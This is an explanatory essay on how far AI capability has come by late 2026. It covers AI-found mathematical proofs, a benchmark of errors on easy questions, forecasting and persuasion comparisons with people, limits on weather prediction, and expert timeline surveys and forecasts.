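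The left side describes how the fluid's velocity u changes as it moves. The right side gives the effects of pressure p, friction within the fluid (with strength ν) and any outside force f. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth, or can become infinitely fast at some point.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force, which is enough to settle the prize problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the speed can become infinite without an outside force. Computers can check both proofs line by line.

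Credit for the September result is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents found the method themselves, they did something no mathematician had managed. If the main idea came from people, the agents still completed an extremely hard proof in under four days, but the result was a joint effort with human mathematicians.

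The other solved problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and proved with AI in November 2026. It limits the difference between the number of primes up to x and a standard estimate to roughly the square root of x. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This version covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original as a special case.

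The 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI posted on 6 October are a better guide to how often AI succeeds than its famous successes are. They contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Its success rate was therefore about 9%, even counting partial progress. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. The day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

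Nobody has given the same 4,000 problems to a group of mathematicians, so the 9% has no human baseline. It would be astonishing if a specialist made headway on 9% of a long list of research problems after one attempt at each. The model might also have solved more with repeated attempts. Still, the figure shows that it cannot now solve every problem people give it.

Several Millennium problems remained open in late November, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge conjecture and on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

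Mathematics as a whole can advance without limit, but once somebody has proved a particular statement, nobody can prove it more thoroughly. A shorter or clearer proof may still be possible.

Some mathematical tasks have limits, and AI has helped to locate one. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and for decades the standard method took about n log n steps for a signal of n numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the minimum is about n√(log n) steps in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, so no machine can do much better within that model, however intelligent it is. For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

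For other tasks, nobody knows whether a limit exists. An elliptic curve is a certain type of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians haven't settled whether ranks have an upper limit.

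### Mistakes on easy questions

Models at the same level as these still get some very easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues at Google built their 544-question benchmark to measure how often. In one question, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

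The questions come in families of four, one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. Most benchmarks would report the share of correct answers. The researchers also calculate the chance that four tries, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

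where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. With six correct answers the result is 1. With five it is 5/15, or a third, although the ordinary score is still 83%. Multiplying the results for all four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 tries in a row succeed.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
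| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The weakest model scores almost as high as the strongest on peak ability, shown in the middle column, but they are 74 points apart in the last column. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind over 16 tries, so a person who read only the usual kind of score would miss most of the difference.

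Only some of these failures are random. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were all random, its 97.8% success rate would give it only a 70% chance of succeeding on all 16 tries. The actual figure is 92.4%, because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Different models also tend to fail the same versions of a question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one version but had little trouble with the other three.

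Visual errors account for about 73% of the wrong answers, mostly miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions. More reasoning doesn't help much with these. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a well-known riddle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

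People and models tend to struggle with different kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question, and human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across the categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures. A person who can prove a theorem can nearly always count mugs, but a model's success at something people find hard is a poor guide to whether it can do something they find easy.

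The benchmark doesn't show that people are more reliable overall. On the original questions in the final set, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, and a dozen models did better on a single try. The researchers didn't test people on 16 tries, so nobody knows how many would beat 92.4%. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right. Because of this selection, the set is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

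Unreliability matters less when something can catch the errors. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer rejects every faulty proof, the chance of at least one correct proof after 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time but nobody can catch its mistakes, the chance of 500 correct steps in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

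How easily answers can be checked probably explains much of the pattern in the results. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and noted that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Driving has no such checker, and a car on the road can't retry after a mistake. Waymo's crash rate counts every failure over 271 million miles, so it is much stricter evidence than a benchmark score.

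### Maximum scores and the rest of the job

| Task | Maximum score | What the job also involves |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding injuries on city streets | Yes, a little short of zero crashes | Freeways, snow, roadworks, police instructions |
| Passing a fixed coding test | Yes, 100% | Deciding what to build, reviewing and releasing it |
| Finishing ever longer software tasks | No | Knowing the project, working with other people |
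| Proving a given statement | Yes, a correct proof | Choosing which statements are worth proving |
| Finding new mathematics | No | Forming new concepts, explaining results |

In every row, the task covers only part of the job. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A car can also request information from a human agent when it encounters something unusual. The crash record is still impressive, but a taxi driver who moved from Phoenix to Minneapolis would be expected to drive in snow during the first winter.

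In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work in software. Naam compares METR-style time horizons, extrapolated from general benchmark scores, with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work that models do inside those companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At the first ratio, a model with a benchmark-based horizon of 33 hours would manage about one hour of real work. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since these aren't METR's own measurements, but that alone can't explain a factor of 33.

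METR gives reasons to expect a gap between its test results and performance in real jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so its programmers resemble new hires who know nothing about the project. An experienced employee might do the same task much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse when its researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

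The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful.

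## Tasks limited by chance or by human judgement

Some crashes happen no matter how well a car drives. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits on performance are common, and that trained people are already close to them in many important tasks. If so, machines could catch up with the best people at those tasks and then have very little room to improve.

### The argument that people are already near the limit

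In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have tools, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it. They grant that people are slow, which is why a chess engine beats everyone and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that most work doesn't need long, high-speed calculations or very fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

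Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many areas the errors trained people still make come mostly from chance, which no machine can remove. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it won't do so at persuading people to act against their own interest. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, since it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

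Narayanan made a broader version of the argument in an interview with EFF, a digital-rights organisation. He said doctors are limited by how much medical research has discovered, not by how fast they think. Writers have reached a different limit, because it isn't clear what better writing would be. The medical example is weaker, since research can raise that limit and AI may do some of the research.

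Scott Alexander, replying for AI Futures, objected that there is no reason to think human evolution produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never meant a biological limit. Better polls make elections more predictable, and training helps people use them. They now say explicitly that irreducible error is not a fixed number. They still hold that forecasting takes little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

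This makes the claim clearer but harder to test. If the experts' tools include the newest AI, their forecasts improve whenever the AI's do, and the AI can outperform them only where they make its answers worse. Evidence could refute only the original version, which limits the experts to simple tools.

### Irreducible error in a forecast

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

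Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Nobody can do better with the same information. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, for a true chance q and a forecast p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. In the example, being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to an unavoidable 0.21. Luck easily hides a difference that small. If every question were like this one, the expected gap between the two forecasters would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

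New information can lower the first term. A better poll might show the chance to be 90% half the time and 50% otherwise. The average chance would still be 70%, but the best achievable score would fall to (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. A machine that found such information could therefore beat a team that made perfect use of the old polls.

### AI against expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that collects new questions every day from nine sources, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction platforms. A program writes others from templates, using data series such as share prices.

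The superforecasters led at first, with a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress at the current rate. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

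The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, made the same complaint in *Not So Fast*. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also object that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. New systems enter every two weeks, so one might also beat the human score by luck.

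Questions from prediction platforms pose a further problem because forecasters also receive the current market price. Two forecasters who both stay near that price will look equally good whatever their skill. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters scored worse than the price and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This result is consistent with prices already being close to the irreducible error, but also with their merely being hard to improve on.

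Backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known, are weaker evidence. The AIA Forecaster narrowly beat superforecasters, 0.108 to 0.111, in a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that some of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date, though its developers found this in only 1.65% of them.

Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid most of these problems, since people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", with the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the next season.

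The scores below use logarithms of probability, and a negative number means the bots did worse. The last column shows what each average means for yes-or-no questions.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Bots' probability for what happened, if the Pros gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
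| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In the spring the Pros gave the better forecast on 64% of questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is also consistent with a true lead of 5 points for either side.

Individual people still did slightly better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, people took the first two places in the spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot was leading the unfinished summer contest on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with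 Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for forecasting, because they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams, and a tie is consistent with that. A tie is also consistent with the bots being on course to overtake those teams.

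### How much room is left in forecasting

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will end up far beyond the top human forecasters. He is arguing with Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on box-office revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games even, with salary caps and drafts. The markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in the football data, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, so world events seem much more predictable than football.

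Alexander then estimates where AI might level off, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, Metaculus's professionals about 35 and the best human team 40 to 50. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models, it reaches 56. If it repeats the best human team's gain over earlier professionals, it reaches 65. A comparison with the handicaps that chess engines can give to grandmasters yields 85. Each figure assumes that AI will repeat one past improvement, so these are guesses, and he presents them as rough.

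Alexander's three hypothetical machines show how little the two sides may disagree about. If a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the machines would, by his arithmetic, estimate 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Even the best machine's advantage over the market is far smaller than a chess engine's advantage over the world champion.

A small advantage per question can still be worth a lot. An AI forecast that Alexander bought took five minutes and cost $8, while a human panel can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Speed may not improve any single forecast, but Alexander thinks it explains much of such profits, because a machine can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week.

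Alexander also suggests that if AI levels off at the top human level in forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, thinks this gives them too much credit, and he seems to be right. A plateau caused by irreducible error would occur because elections are unpredictable. It would not be evidence of a similar limit in proving theorems, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct.

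The tournaments also cover only some kinds of forecast. The remaining challenges listed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) include conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. These questions are closer to what a government would want to know, but they are harder to grade because only one election result happens.

### Persuasion

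Much of the evidence on persuasion doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They criticise experiments in which an AI only had to change what people said they believed, or talk them into giving a £20 bonus to charity, something people often do anyway. The elite debaters who lost to AI in 2026 were also competing to change opinions. The AI's advantage disappeared when researchers capped the speed and length of its replies.

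*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for persuading others. Participants took a quiz for money while chatting with one of these persuaders, who pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. They went along with Claude about 7.6 percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, participants who chatted with Claude answered less accurately, and so earned less, than those who chatted with a person.

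These quiz takers acted against their interest, but only because they believed something false, and they lost little. Getting someone to hand over their savings, or to do something they know is dangerous, is a different task. Researchers can't ethically test this with real savings or real danger, so nobody knows the upper limit on success.

AI's advantage appears to come from supplying many facts quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims in a conversation, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This fits the experiment with the debaters, since a person can't look up and type a dozen relevant facts in a few seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that speed seldom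 matters fails for persuasion by text, though the small gap under equal conditions suggests they may be right about the quality of the arguments.

### Weather

Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, meteorologists have estimated that day-to-day forecasts can reach only about two weeks ahead, because small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this limit with detailed simulations in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* At the time, useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead. They found that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend this by up to 5 days.

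Machine-learning models have since overtaken the best conventional ones. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from four decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared it with the main ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions. GenCast was more accurate on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. But the margins were modest. For the tracks of tropical cyclones, its advantage amounted to about half a day of extra warning. One would expect such widespread but small gains near a limit.

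The limit on useful weather forecasts may be further away than two weeks. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, its best forecasts for 2020. With these conditions, the error at 10 days fell by 86% and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

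Nobody could have issued those forecasts, because the method used the later weather to choose the starting conditions. Some of the changes also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In a different model, the same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21%, at four days. A more serious doubt is that GraphCast may share a defect that Selz and Craig (2023) found in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model. Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. The two-week figure now looks less certain, but nobody has come close to showing that daily forecasts are possible a month ahead.

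### Scores that depend on human judgement

In some tasks, the limit comes from mistakes in the answer key. If people labelled the test data and 5% of the labels are wrong, a system that is always right will score about 95%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. On a test with 3.3% of its labels wrong, a system can score above 96.7% only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

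Researchers can remove the limit set by human judgement by grading programs against a more accurate standard. If they grade a program that reads scans by whether it agrees with radiologists, they can't tell whether it is better than the radiologists, but they can if they check its readings against later biopsies.

No test like a biopsy can settle matters of taste. If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, the best prediction of a random reader's choice is A, which is right 70% of the time. Two readers picked at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A machine can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, just by knowing the majority view. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found something like this when GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human choices 85% of the time, against 81% between two people. Since knowing the majority view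 could produce such a gap, the result doesn't mean GPT-4 had superhuman taste.

AI may have more room to surpass humans at producing work people like than at predicting their choices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), professionally trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but the preference reversed after the researchers trained a model further on each author's books. So expert readers can prefer AI writing to that of trained writers even if Narayanan is right that there is no clear standard of better writing.

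### Telling a limited task from a limited system

The writers' lead came from the limits of the AI systems of the time, since more training on the same task removed it. The Metaculus professionals' lead in 2025 also came from such limits. It shrank from 20 points to about 1 in less than a year, and world events can hardly have become that much more predictable in that time.

It is harder to show that a small gap comes from the task. The case is strongest for weather beyond two weeks and for predicting one reader's choice, because the argument for a limit doesn't depend on how well any particular system performs. No such limit has been calculated for elections and wars, and the only evidence for one is that experts, machines and markets have scored similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of that convergence is plausible, and it would be much better supported if the scores stayed similar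 while the models kept improving at everything else. In July 2026, Alexander thought two more years should settle the question.

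## When experts expect machines to surpass people, and how past dates fared

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some timelines come from surveys of researchers, others from mathematical models or one person's judgement. At the end of 2026, well-known forecasters gave dates from 2027 to 2040. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because of how people ask the question.

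### One group of researchers, dates decades apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and judge what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt.

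Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060, so it moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Averaging experts' forecasts can produce a date that none of them would pick. Suppose one researcher gives even odds that machines will surpass people within 10 years and is certain they will by year 30, while another sees no chance of it for 50 years. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% at year 30.

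Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Overall, the respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years away | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task: in which year will the chance reach 50%? | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task: what is the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 34 | 2057 |
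| Every task, both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Human level in the respondent's own field, from its progress so far | 19 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 93 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations makes little logical sense. A job consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better could already do every job. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

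Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions drew different answers. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking about a surgeon at work probably brings more obstacles to mind than the words "every task" do.

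This gap is larger than any change of opinion between the surveys, so the year 2047 means little unless we know which question was asked. The shift since 2022 is more informative because the questions stayed almost the same. Even the version of the question that drew later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

Only 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether this distorted the results and found no evidence of a large distortion. But AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and just 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

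Earlier polls have worse selection bias. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of that poll's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates. They may know more about the subject, but people who think AGI is a century away are also less likely to join the field.

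*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the 50% date was 2060. The organisers also resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that these researchers expected the progress of the next few years.

Dates from mathematical models vary even more than people's forecasts. Grace and colleagues list median dates from 2052, for a model that uses biology to estimate the computing power AI needs, to later than 3000, for one that depends on the rate of new insights. The median forecast on Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and had moved to 2031 in 2025.

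### How old predictions turned out

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline. An automatic prover settled an old question in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996, but clearly important results came only in 2026. In 1965 Simon also wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That prediction was off by at least four decades.

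*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts a less hopeful set of predictions, from a poll Donald Michie conducted at a lecture series in London in 1972. Most respondents thought that something like human-level intelligence would take at least 50 years, and it had not arrived by 2022.

Experts overestimated how long computers would take to beat people at Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

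Driverless cars came later than their makers promised. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, but Tesla didn't begin its robotaxi service until 2025.

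*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the 352 researchers who answered a 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing truck drivers by 2027. By 2023, researchers expected this to happen later. They had also moved 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey to later dates, although they expected machines to do *every* task 14 years sooner. Perhaps they had learned that particular problems are difficult while growing more impressed with AI in general, but it's hard to see how both changes could be right.

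The forecasts were most strikingly wrong about mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem. That implied the mathematics would come in 2043 at the earliest, but AI settled a Millennium problem in September 2026. The same respondents thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a whole payment-processing website, or train an existing language model further without help. Agents can now finish a working week of programming, so they have probably reached both milestones early.

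The errors went in both directions, so people can't correct for them by shifting every forecast the same way. Simon, Brin and Musk predicted dates that were too early, while Hut, Coulom and the 2023 respondents predicted dates that were too late. Enthusiasm among the builders can't explain the pattern, because Coulom was a builder too and his date was too late.

Detailed forecasts are easier to check. The *AI 2027* scenario included numerical predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. Both helped write the scenario, so they were assessing their own predictions. Still, predicting progress a third too fast is a small error for this field.

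### The dates on offer at the end of 2026

The Free Press Journal reported in October that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported a new estimate from Legg, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate that Patel published the same month.

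AI Futures also brought its dates forward. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, includes a simpler model from February by Thomas Kwa.

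| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
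| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kwa's model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Several of these forecasts could all be correct. A machine that can do what people typically can might exist in 2027, even if full automation doesn't arrive until 2040. Hassabis's standard is much higher than Legg's. One test Hassabis proposes is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

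The main disagreement is over how soon machines will beat the best people. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field a year or so after that. Legg has changed his mind less than the others, since by 2011 he had already published a forecast for human-level AI centred on 2028.

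### How a model turns a trend into a date

Most of AI Futures' dates depend on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that time the forecast came from METR's time horizon. A simplified version of the calculation is

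T = d × log₂(H/h)

where T is the wait, h is the present horizon, H is the horizon that an Automated Coder needs and d is the doubling time. In the April update, Kokotajlo lowered H from three years of work to one and d from 5.5 months to 4. Suppose the present horizon is two hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old settings then give a wait of 64 months and the new ones 40. The full model is more complicated and also allows for AI that speeds up its own development.

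The change in d came from new measurements, while the change in H was a judgement Kokotajlo made after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In August the group acknowledged how weak this part of the method was, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling. For an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI, that value is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, which means the engineer works three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is enough.

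### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI Futures moved its dates in November because of a METR report on one company, Anthropic. Between August and October, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research there. They looked at internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

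The doubling is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

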